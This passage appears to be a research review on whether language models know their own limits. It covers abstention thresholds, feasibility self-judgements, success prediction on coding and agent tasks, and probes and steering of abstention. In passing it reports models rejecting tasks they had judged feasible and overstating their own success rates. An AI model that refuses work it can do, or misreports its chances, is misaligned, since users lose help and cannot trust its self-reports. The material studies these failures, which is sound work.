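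Training with four thresholds instead of two helped. The model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never answered a question at a stricter threshold if it had abstained at a looser one. At 0.75, it still scored no better than it would have by always abstaining, and the request for a short reply still removed its caution. This version also had 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

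To test whether the model had learned about its own limits, Moon trained another copy on estimates of a different model's chances of answering correctly. For OLMo 3, that copy chose which questions to answer just as well, so the training had probably taught it which questions are hard in general. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model's own estimates worked slightly better than another's, and training raised its score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088. The failure with OLMo 3 therefore doesn't occur with every model, though the Qwen result comes from a single training run.

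Training the stated confidence instead of the decision gave worse results. Two of three trained copies of OLMo 3 stated 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers or more. This made them less overconfident on average, but a confidence that almost never varies can't be used to tell wrong answers from right ones.

Other researchers have had mixed results with reinforcement learning, according to Moon. Wu and colleagues (2025) put the threshold in the prompt, but their trained model's decisions remained insensitive to it. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model responded only weakly to the penalty in its prompt. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, those models did better than an outside threshold at high penalties. A developer who always needs the same level of caution may therefore do better to train for that level than to state it in the prompt.

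## Asking a model which tasks it can do

People ask models to do tasks as well as answer questions. Before giving a model a faulty program to repair, a developer may ask whether it can do the job. The model's reply is a *feasibility judgement*. Researchers test these judgements in two ways. In one, a model generates tasks that it labels feasible or infeasible, and later judges whether it can do them. In the other, a model predicts whether it will succeed at a task, and a grader checks whether it did.

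### Tasks that the model invents

Most tests of self-knowledge use a fixed set of unanswerable questions, which reflects people's ideas of what a model can't do. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, let five models set their own limits instead. Each model wrote tasks near the edge of its abilities, some feasible and some infeasible. Every infeasible task had to have one of 11 reasons, which belong to five types of self-knowledge. The examples here are ones that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote:

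| Type | Reasons a task is infeasible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ceiling | Too little expertise, too much computation, or an illogical task | Specify a complete scramjet engine for flight at Mach 7 |
| Contextual awareness | Missing or incoherent context | Fix an error in a function that the prompt leaves out |
| Identification of ambiguity | A vague task, or no scientific consensus | Give a definitive explanation of how human consciousness evolved |
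| Ethical integrity | Malicious intent or an offensive topic | Explain how to get into private networks without permission |
| Temporal perception | An unclear time setting, or events after the training data end | Analyse the effects of the 2024 Olympic Games in Paris |

Only some of these are limits of the model. Nobody can definitively explain consciousness, and declining to help with a break-in is a refusal, though the study counts it as a limit too.

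Each model wrote about 450 tasks of each kind. The researchers removed malformed ones, drew 400 feasible and 400 infeasible tasks at random, and gave them back to the same model. The model could do the task, which counted as judging it feasible, or call it infeasible and pick a reason. That gives five possible outcomes:

| | Later does the task | Later calls it infeasible for the same reason | Later calls it infeasible for another reason |
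|---|---|---|---|
| Written as infeasible | N(r,f) | N(r,r) | N(r,r′) |

| | Later does the task | Later calls it infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Written as feasible | N(f,f) | N(f,r) |

Kale and Nadadur calculate three scores from these counts:

accuracy = [N(f,f) + N(r,r)] / all tasks

foresight = N(r,r) / [N(r,f) + N(r,r) + N(r,r′)]

insight = N(r,r) / [N(f,r) + N(r,r) + N(r,r′)]

Foresight is the share of tasks the model wrote as infeasible that it later rejected for the same reason. Insight is the share of later rejections that match the original label and reason. All three scores count a changed reason as an error, even if the model called the task infeasible both times.

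### A plain prompt and a more demanding one

The study compared a plain prompt with one that added two ingredients. The first was a challenge, which here means part of the instructions rather than a dispute about an earlier answer. The second was question-analysis prompting, which Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues proposed in 2024 for reasoning problems. It tells the model to analyse the question before answering it. In this table, the first number in each cell is for the plain prompt and the second is for the combined one:

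| Model | Accuracy | Foresight | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 0.81 | 0.62 → 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.78 → 0.83 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.69 → 0.64 |

There is no clear effect on accuracy. With 800 tasks, an accuracy of about 0.78 has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 4 points in either direction. GPT-4o's gain of 3 points is within that range, and Mistral's loss of 4 is at its edge. The average change across the five models is close to zero.

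GPT-4o's foresight rose by 14 points, which is too much for chance. But the gain came from giving the same reason more often, and agreement about feasibility itself did not improve. We can check this because half of the tasks were feasible and half infeasible, so the three scores determine all five counts. With the plain prompt, for example, GPT-4o's foresight of 0.67 means that N(r,r) was 268. Its accuracy of 0.77 means that N(f,f) and N(r,r) came to 616, so N(f,f) was 348. The model therefore rejected the other 52 of its 400 feasible tasks, or 13%. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table, though rounding in the published scores could put each figure off by about two points:

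| Model | Own feasible tasks later rejected | Own infeasible tasks later attempted | Same verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19% → 19% | 22% → 24% | 79% → 79% |
| GPT-4o | 13% → 21% | 5% → 2% | 91% → 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% → 35% | 2% → 1% | 84% → 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% → 13% | 11% → 11% | 91% → 88% |
| Mistral Large | 15% → 20% | 6% → 8% | 89% → 86% |

With the combined prompt, four of the five models rejected more of the tasks they had written as feasible, and for GPT-4o and Gemini the increase is too large to be chance. The models may have become more cautious when judging tasks, or they may have written harder ones. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the combined prompt was used for both writing and judging, so the tasks changed too. Kale and Nadadur also didn't test the challenge and the question analysis separately. A better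 experiment would keep the tasks fixed and vary only whether the judging prompt included the challenge, the question analysis, both, or neither.

The best accuracy Kale and Nadadur found was 80%, so the models were inconsistent at least 20% of the time. They report this correctly in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they reverse it, writing that even leading models are "not sure of their own capabilities more than 80% of the time". The 20% also includes cases where a model kept its verdict but changed its reason. GPT-4o changed its verdict on only about a tenth of the tasks.

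### Consistent but possibly wrong

Nobody graded the models' attempts. A model that wrongly classifies a task as feasible, and does so again when given the task back, counts as accurate. One task Claude classified as feasible was to write a story of exactly 200 words without repeating a word, in which every third word is an adjective, every fourth has two syllables, every fifth begins with the last letter of the word before it, and every seventh is a compound. Claude might well fail at this, but the study would count its judgement as correct as long as it tried.

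The study's measure of overconfidence has the same problem. Kale and Nadadur call a model overconfident if it rejects tasks it wrote as feasible, and conservative if it attempts tasks it wrote as infeasible. This assumes that the later verdict is the right one. They combine the two rates into a *confidence balance*:

confidence balance = (overconfidence − conservatism) / the larger of the two

The balance, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.90 for the functional ceiling and 0.61 for ethics, where models wrote tasks as acceptable and then declined to do them. It averaged −0.35 for context and −0.38 for ambiguity. The balance shows the direction of the inconsistency but not its size. GPT-4o scored 1 for the functional ceiling after rejecting roughly 18% of its feasible tasks of that type, but a model that rejected one task out of 80 and never erred in the other direction would also score 1.

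Kale and Nadadur conclude that contextual awareness is a particular weakness, and GPT-4o's accuracy on it was only 0.64. But by the same arithmetic as before, GPT-4o gave the same verdict on about nine-tenths of those tasks. When its answer changed, usually only the reason was different, most often shifting from incoherent context to an illogical task. One of Claude's examples, which fits either reason, asks for a five-year business plan for a company whose "profit margins photosynthesize market share".

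### Altered versions of the same task

In a follow-up, Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, asked whether models judge a task feasible because they have memorized similar problems. Four models wrote difficult tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine, each "just the right side of your feasibility boundary". A second prompt asked the model to confirm that the task was feasible. The researchers then altered each task in three steps:

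1. Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced technical terms with related ones from the same field.
2. Google Translate put the instructions, but not the data, into German, Spanish or French.
3. A program changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered any lists whose order didn't matter.

For each field, they made three altered versions of each of 34 tasks, giving 408 altered tasks per model, and had the model either solve each one briefly or call it infeasible. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each rejected 79% of the altered tasks, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. The headline claim that models are inconsistent more than 45% of the time therefore reflects the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most consistent of the four. The published version (Kale, 2026) repeats this claim.

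The rejections are weak evidence of memorization because the study reports no control in which the model judged the unaltered tasks with the final prompt. GPT-4o had already rejected 13–21% of its own unaltered tasks in *Line of Duty*, so some of the 79% would probably have been rejected anyway. The alterations could also have made tasks unsolvable. If a program changes every number in a table of probabilities, for instance, the numbers may no longer add up to 1. The researchers checked only 10% of the altered tasks by hand. Since the original tasks were supposed to be barely feasible, even a small increase in difficulty could justify rejecting them.

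Kale and Nadadur also never checked whether the original tasks resembled problems in the training data. They point to high scores in science and medicine, where standard problems are common. The average rejection rate was highest in science, at 84%, but in medicine it was 61%, the same as in technology. Their second measure, which counts disagreements among the versions of a task, also has errors. Claude's overall score is given as 0.32, but its scores in the four fields range from 0.36 to 0.48, and an average can't be lower than all the scores it combines.

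If a model gives contradictory answers about whether it can do a task, they can't both be right, so comparing them can show that its judgement is unreliable without any grading. To find out which answer is wrong, and whether the task is really beyond the model, someone has to let the model try it and check the result.

### Predicting success and then trying

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark in one attempt. They warned the models that failure would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they had the models write the code and tested it.

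Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, despite the warning. Most were still better than chance, as measured by AUROC, at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several non-Claude models. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before predicting whether it would. The results therefore apply to models without hidden reasoning, which users would normally leave on.

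Overconfidence persists in newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer, and asked them to predict their success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. Weaker models may overestimate themselves more partly because they have more room to do so.

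### Learning from failure

A model might correct its overconfidence after seeing itself fail. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. Its earlier decisions, programs and results stayed in the conversation. They ran 512 of these sequences, choosing the tasks so that the model could solve half of them.

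We can write the average profit per contract in terms of *a*, the share of solvable tasks the model accepts, and *b*, the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts.

profit = (a − b) / 2

A model earns nothing if it accepts every contract or declines every one, and 50 cents per contract if it chooses perfectly. Suppose a model accepts 98% of solvable tasks and 85% of unsolvable ones. Its d′, which measures how well it discriminates between the two, is about 1, and it earns 6.5 cents per contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts 69% of solvable tasks and 31% of unsolvable ones, it earns 19 cents, nearly three times as much, although its d′ is still about 1.

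Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something like this. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose although its AUROC didn't. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they declined more contracts. Even these models kept predicting success more than half the time, despite earlier results to the contrary.

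The failures may not be the only cause of this caution. The system prompt told the models that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", and that they should be more judicious in future. An experiment with the same failures but without this advice would show how much the models learned from experience. The tasks were also unusually clear-cut. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that all of them had failed (with small adjustments for two models released later). A model could therefore do well just by recognizing which tasks are hard in general.

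Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, and that poor estimates caused the poor results. The models mostly accepted a contract when their stated chance was above some threshold. But each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same short reply, so the two could match even if the estimate didn't cause the decision. The researchers also inferred each threshold from the decisions. They never varied the payoffs, so the result doesn't conflict with the *I-CALM* experiments, in which GPT-5 mini barely responded to a penalty a hundred times larger.

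### Judging a job while doing it

An *agent* is a model that uses tools to work through a job that can take dozens of steps, for example by searching files and running commands. It should be able to estimate its chances of success more accurately as it works, because it can use the results of the steps so far.

Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, asking ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool use. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at the end than at the start at telling the repairs they would complete from those they would fail. The Sonnet models improved at this at first, then fell below their starting level, because their confidence rose quickly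 on the repairs they would complete and then slowly caught up on the ones they would fail. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) supports asking whether the agent will eventually succeed rather than whether its current step is correct, because a long task has many valid routes and the correctness of a single step is often unclear. It also cautions that scoring these estimates across every step of every task mixes the agent's foresight with its progress and the task's difficulty. Barkan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing different tasks at the same step, but an agent can still score well by recognizing hard tasks.

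The wording of the request also matters. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, running on the same model, then estimated the chance of success. In one condition it explored the code before any repair. In another it reviewed the finished repair, and in a third it reviewed the repair with instructions to hunt for bugs first. Each cell gives overconfidence in percentage points, then AUROC:

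| Model and success rate | Before the repair | Ordinary review | Bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 35, 0.62 | 39, 0.58 | 26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 77, 0.53 | 55, 0.51 | 40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 37, 0.64 | 34, 0.55 | 20, 0.64 |

Seeing the finished repair didn't help. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the repair was written, though with 100 tasks none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair reassures the model reviewing it, much as models in the earlier tests found their own wrong answers plausible.

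The instruction to hunt for bugs lowered every model's confidence. To test whether it also helped the models tell successful repairs from failed ones, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in confidence on each group. GPT's average estimate fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the prompt only made its estimates more pessimistic. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. For these two, the prompt may have exposed real faults, but the differences could still be due to chance. In one case, an ordinary review gave an 85% chance of success to a repair that later failed. The bug-hunting review gave it 25% because it found that another part of the program would drop the new information.

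For GPT, a developer could get better-calibrated estimates without changing the prompt. When Kaddour and colleagues statistically adjusted its ordinary estimates to match the success rate, the calibration error fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But the adjusted estimates have an AUROC of only 0.58, so they do little to separate good repairs from bad ones.

Doubt that grows during the work can be equally uninformative. When a second agent watched a repair, its confidence fell in 97% of Claude's cases and 71% of GPT's, by similar amounts whether the repair succeeded or failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude gave its repairs an average 17% chance of success, which was below its true success rate. Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite in Claude Sonnet models, whose confidence rose. Their study used different tasks and models, and its agents reported on their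 own work, which an agent may judge differently from someone else's.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Models do even worse at predicting what an experiment will find. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers. The papers were published after March 2025, too recently for the models to have learned the results in training, and web search was turned off so the models couldn't look them up. The models predicted each result and rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to answer the question without running the experiment.

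The models got between 14% and 26% of the results right, and human experts about 20%. Only the experts' ratings predicted their accuracy. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated as impossible to answer without the experiment, and about 80% on those they rated as very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whichever rating they gave.

The experts can't have been this sure very often. If they were right on 80% of the questions they rated highest and at least 5% of the others, they can have given the highest rating to at most a fifth of the questions, because otherwise their overall accuracy would exceed 20%. Those highest-rated predictions are still useful, since a laboratory could act on them and test the rest.

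The models did better on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible. So some questions were easier for both models and people, and the experts could recognize them but the models couldn't. Giving the models relevant background facts raised their accuracy by about 3 points but barely changed their confidence.

Here the model rates whether anyone could work out the result from the information given, while the question in the programming tests was about the model's own ability. A model might rate a question correctly and still answer it wrong because it lacked the skill. That can explain some errors on questions rated 5, but not why accuracy was no lower on questions rated 1.

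### Training a model to judge its own ability

Training might produce good feasibility judgements if prompting doesn't. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) first tried a prompt alone in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They asked models, including members of the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, whether they would solve each of 490 maths problems themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right in a separate test.

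They then trained six open models on this choice. To find out what a model could do, they had it attempt each problem five times. They labelled a maths problem solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question solvable if at least three were. These labels only approximate a model's real limit, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try will fail all five tries 59% of the time.

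Training can also move the limit that the model is learning to recognize, because the same parameters do the judging and the solving. Yang and colleagues therefore tested what each model could solve again after training. Their main score averages two F-scores, one for the choice to solve and one for the choice to delegate. A model that attempted everything and could solve 80% of the problems would get 0.44. Here are the maths results for four of the models, with the share of their original solving ability that they kept:

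| Model | Untrained score | Trained on labels: score | Ability kept | Reinforcement learning: score | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 11% | 0.80 | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13% | 0.80 | 101% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89% | 0.77 | 101% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2% | 0.89 | 102% |

Three of the four models lost most of their ability when trained to output only the label. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a correct choice after some written reasoning, left that ability intact. Its advantage was smaller in science, where two of the supervised methods did slightly better for Qwen3-14B.

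The gains came from better discrimination as well as greater caution. One supervised method taught Qwen3-4B to imitate a stronger model's explanations of each label. The trained model chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79% of its choices were right, so it would have done better by attempting everything. The published figures imply that it delegated 40% of the problems it couldn't solve and 12% of those it could, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. After reinforcement learning, the shares were 56% and 3%, and d′ was about 2.1.

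Qwen3-4B's choices about which maths problems to delegate were good enough to be useful. On its own, it got 69% of the problems right. Accuracy rose to 80% when a much larger model answered the 73 problems Qwen3-4B had chosen to delegate, compared with 72% when the larger model answered 73 problems picked at random.

The training also carried over to other subjects. Before training, Qwen3-4B offered to solve all 722 programming problems. After training on science questions alone, it offered to solve 89% of them, and its score rose from 0.41 to 0.63. On a separate set of olympiad maths problems, the version trained on maths attempted 91% of the easiest and 6% of the hardest.

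A model could do all this by learning which problems are hard for any model, as the trained copy of OLMo 3 probably did in Moon's experiments with stated thresholds. Yang and colleagues tested for this by comparing the choices of two Qwen models with each model's own success rate on the programming problems and with that of another model, OLMoE. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, each model's choices still correlated with its own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. The correlation with OLMoE's success rate, controlling for the model's own, was at most 0.09.

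That suggests some knowledge of the particular model, but OLMoE may be too weak for a fair comparison. It uses only about a billion parameters at a time, and if it fails nearly all the harder problems, its success rate can't show which of those are hardest. The Qwen models' choices could then reflect general difficulty that OLMoE's results don't capture. A comparison between models of similar ability, like the one Kadavath and colleagues made for trivia, would be more convincing.

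## What happens inside a model when it abstains

A model may reply "I don't know" because of an internal signal that the fact is missing, or just because of a cue in the question, such as a recent date. Researchers with access to the model's internals can try to tell which. As a model processes text, its successive layers compute long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model is about to abstain. *Activation steering* changes the activations while the model runs. Researchers typically average the activations for questions the model declines, subtract the average for questions it answers, and add the difference, called a *direction*, to the activations for a new question.

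A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Steering along a direction may change the model's behaviour even if the model does not normally rely on that direction.

### A recent date or a familiar name

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, wrote 784 questions to separate whether a model lacks the answer from whether the question is about events after its training data end, since the two usually go together. Some of the questions were about obscure earlier facts. Asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong actor. It got 156 of the 296 questions about earlier events wrong and did not abstain on any of them. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about later events, nearly all of which mentioned a year. Kazei concludes that this model abstains in response to a recent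 date rather than because it is uncertain.

The date can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen also gave wrong answers to 246 of the later questions. Kazei trained a probe to distinguish these wrong answers from the abstentions, using the activations just before the first word of the reply. The probe was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that saw only the wording of the question. But a probe trained to predict whether Qwen's answer would be right beat the best text-based classifier by at most 3 points, which is within the noise. The activations therefore clearly helped predict whether Qwen would abstain, but were little help in predicting whether its answer would be correct.

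Other models may contain more information about their own errors. On two sets of trivia questions, a probe for correct answers in Llama 3.2 3B beat the text-based classifiers by 21 to 25 points, compared with about 4 points for Qwen on one of those sets. Kazei suggests that training explains the difference, since Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions it had confidently got wrong.

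A familiar name can also cue a model to answer. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues studied Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into *features*, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. As Kazei recounts, features for known entities suppressed refusals. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), that model declines by default, and features for known entities switch the default off. If these features become active when the model doesn't have the answer, it makes one up. In experiments, altering these features produced both refusals and hallucinations.

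A model's internal signal that it recognizes a name is only a rough guide to whether it knows a particular fact. A question about an obscure early Oasis concert might activate the features for a known entity because the band is famous, even if the model never learned the answer. The mechanism also differs between models. Kazei searched 32,768 features in Qwen3-1.7B and found several linked to abstaining but none that marked made-up answers. In that model, answering seems to be the default.

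### Confidence before abstention is possible

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence determines when it abstains. Their four-phase study used SimpleQA questions with four answer options each.

In the first phase, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 questions with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate its confidence in its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Because the models could not yet abstain, neither measure could simply reflect a decision to do so.

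GPT-4o's adjusted probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75. The reported AUROC was 0.90 on the separate questions used to make the adjustment, a surprisingly large difference between two samples of 1,000.

The second phase added a fifth option, which meant abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues modelled each decision with a logistic regression:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β0 + βC × confidence + βD × difficulty)

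The function σ converts any number into a probability. Confidence is the adjusted probability from the first phase. Difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so 0 marks the hardest questions. The model's *implicit threshold*, −β0/βC, is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain when difficulty is 0. The *policy temperature*, 1/|βC|, measures how gradually the model moves from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises.

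For Qwen, β0 was 3.017 and βC was −4.510. Its implicit threshold was therefore 3.017/4.510, or 67%, and its policy temperature was 1/4.510, or 22 percentage points. Its chance of abstaining was 50% when its confidence was at the threshold and 27% when its confidence was 22 points higher.

At average difficulty, the thresholds were 38% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek. The paper reports 77% for GPT-4o, but dividing the published coefficients for confidence alone (2.746/4.871) gives 56%. Difficulty had little effect on GPT-4o's abstentions, so including it should not move the threshold by 21 points, and the true value is unclear.

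Confidence was by far the best predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions, with a standardized effect of 0.99, about ten times that of the question's difficulty, how easily relevant Wikipedia passages could be found, or any measure of the question's wording and topic. This is good evidence against the idea that GPT-4o abstains based only on a question's surface features, though the measures of wording and topic captured only 23% of the variation between questions. Even with every predictor included, the regression left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.14 (0 means no better than always predicting the average abstention rate, and 1 means a perfect fit).

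The abstentions were also poor at picking out errors. The first phase supplies forced answers, so we can estimate d′ if we assume that the answers would have stayed the same:

| Model | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 80% | 87% | 0.30 |
| Qwen 80B | 39% | 53% | 0.35 |

(The paper's figures for Gemma are inconsistent and give a d′ of about 0.2 or 0.4, depending on which are right.) A model's abstentions can therefore depend partly on its confidence even when it withholds nearly as many right answers as wrong ones.

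The prompt may be partly to blame, because it urged caution and wrongly suggested that some questions had no correct option, as did the cautious prompt in Kumaran's separate study of stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. The results therefore describe models that abstain readily when a prompt urges caution.

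### Steering confidence

The third phase tested whether changing a model's confidence would change how often it abstained. This required access to activations, so Kumaran and colleagues used only Gemma. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained. In half of them, its best answer was much more probable than the abstention option, and in the other half the two were close. They used the difference between the two halves' average activations as a "high confidence" direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations for 500 other questions.

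Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. Gemma correctly answered 59% of the questions it attempted in the first case and 54% in the second. These figures imply that, for every 100 questions, going from the high-confidence steering to the low-confidence steering removed about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 28 wrong ones, so the extra abstentions were only slightly better than random at catching errors.

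Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes that might produce it. They considered a change in confidence, measured as the shift in probability from the abstention option to the best answer, and a change in policy, meaning that the model abstained more or less often at the same level of confidence. The change in confidence accounted for 67% of the total effect and the change in policy for 26%. When they controlled for difficulty, the change in confidence accounted for 71%.

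This is weaker evidence for a separate sense of confidence than it appears. Gemma abstained whenever abstention was its most probable option. The measure of confidence included the probability of abstaining, so it was bound to account for much of the change in abstention. The steering direction also came from questions sorted partly by that probability, so it may represent a readiness to abstain as much as doubt about the answer. A cleaner test would build the direction from the first phase, when the model could not abstain.

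### Stating the threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to estimate silently how likely their answer was to be correct, and to abstain if the estimate was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Kumaran and colleagues added the threshold to the regression, still using confidence from the first phase. For GPT-4o, the two had similar standardized effects, 1.03 for the threshold and 1.09 for confidence.

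The next table compares the four models with one that follows the instruction exactly. The second column shows how many points the threshold must rise to offset one extra point of confidence. The third gives the stated threshold at which a model with 80% confidence abstains half the time, with difficulty held at zero.

| Model | Threshold offset by one point of confidence | Abstains half the time at | Policy temperature |
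|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rule-follower | 1 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 31 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% | 29 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% | 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% | 17 |

DeepSeek's almost perfect result here applies to questions of difficulty zero, which GPT-4o got wrong every time. By the same regression, DeepSeek would abstain half the time on a question of average difficulty only at a threshold of about 96%. Its abstention rate also rose very gradually with the threshold. With 80% confidence on such a question, it would abstain about 8% of the time at a threshold of 0 and only about half the time at a threshold of 100%. Unlike the small models in Moon's tests, which largely ignored the threshold, these models responded to it, but none applied it precisely.

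Gemma's abstention depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the chosen wording was not a rare exception. But because the researchers chose it for its effect, Gemma looks more responsive than it would be to a typical prompt.

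The multiple-choice format is another limitation. The models had to answer with a single number, so they couldn't reason first. The experiments don't show whether confidence controls abstention the same way when a model writes a full reply.

The models' own ratings of their answers were worse than the adjusted probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. Yet in all four models, the ratings helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. This agrees with Kumaran's separate study, in which stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness.

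Probes of Gemma's activations support the same conclusion. Just before the answer, a probe could predict whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59. Once the researchers removed what the two measures of confidence explained, the rest of that prediction was barely better than chance at predicting abstention, with an AUROC of 0.51. Other information in the activations predicted abstention well, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers accounted for both measures. They don't know what that information is, but the question's topic alone is unlikely to explain it, because it mostly appeared as the model processed the answer options.

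### Ignorance, ambiguity and refusal

If abstention and safety refusal share internal mechanisms, training or steering one could change the other. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two in three open models and in versions of those models given extra training in both. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set had one question about something invented or unsupported, one request for something that policy forbids, and two harmless, answerable versions of these.

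For each kind of refusal, the researchers calculated a direction by taking the average difference between the activations for the refused prompts and for their answerable versions. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

A probe trained on safety refusals correctly sorted 80–86% of the knowledge prompts, but one trained on knowledge refusals correctly sorted only 58–63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would get 50%. The directions for the two kinds of refusal separated most clearly in the last layers, which favoured words such as "presently" for missing knowledge and "illegal" for safety. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason.

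Itai and colleagues added ambiguous questions, such as asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out without saying which version. They found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B, with cosine similarities of 0.19 between ignorance and safety, 0.16 between ignorance and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. These values are low but above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions. Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement with Son and colleagues, who matched the topics of the two kinds of refusal and reported the layer with the greatest similarity. Itai and colleagues used different topics and compared the directions with the strongest effects, which came from different layers.

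The evidence therefore supports a partly shared tendency to decline, but the size of the overlap is uncertain. Both studies represented ignorance mainly with questions about invented things, so they provide less evidence about what happens when a model fails to recall the name of a real band.

### More caution or better selection

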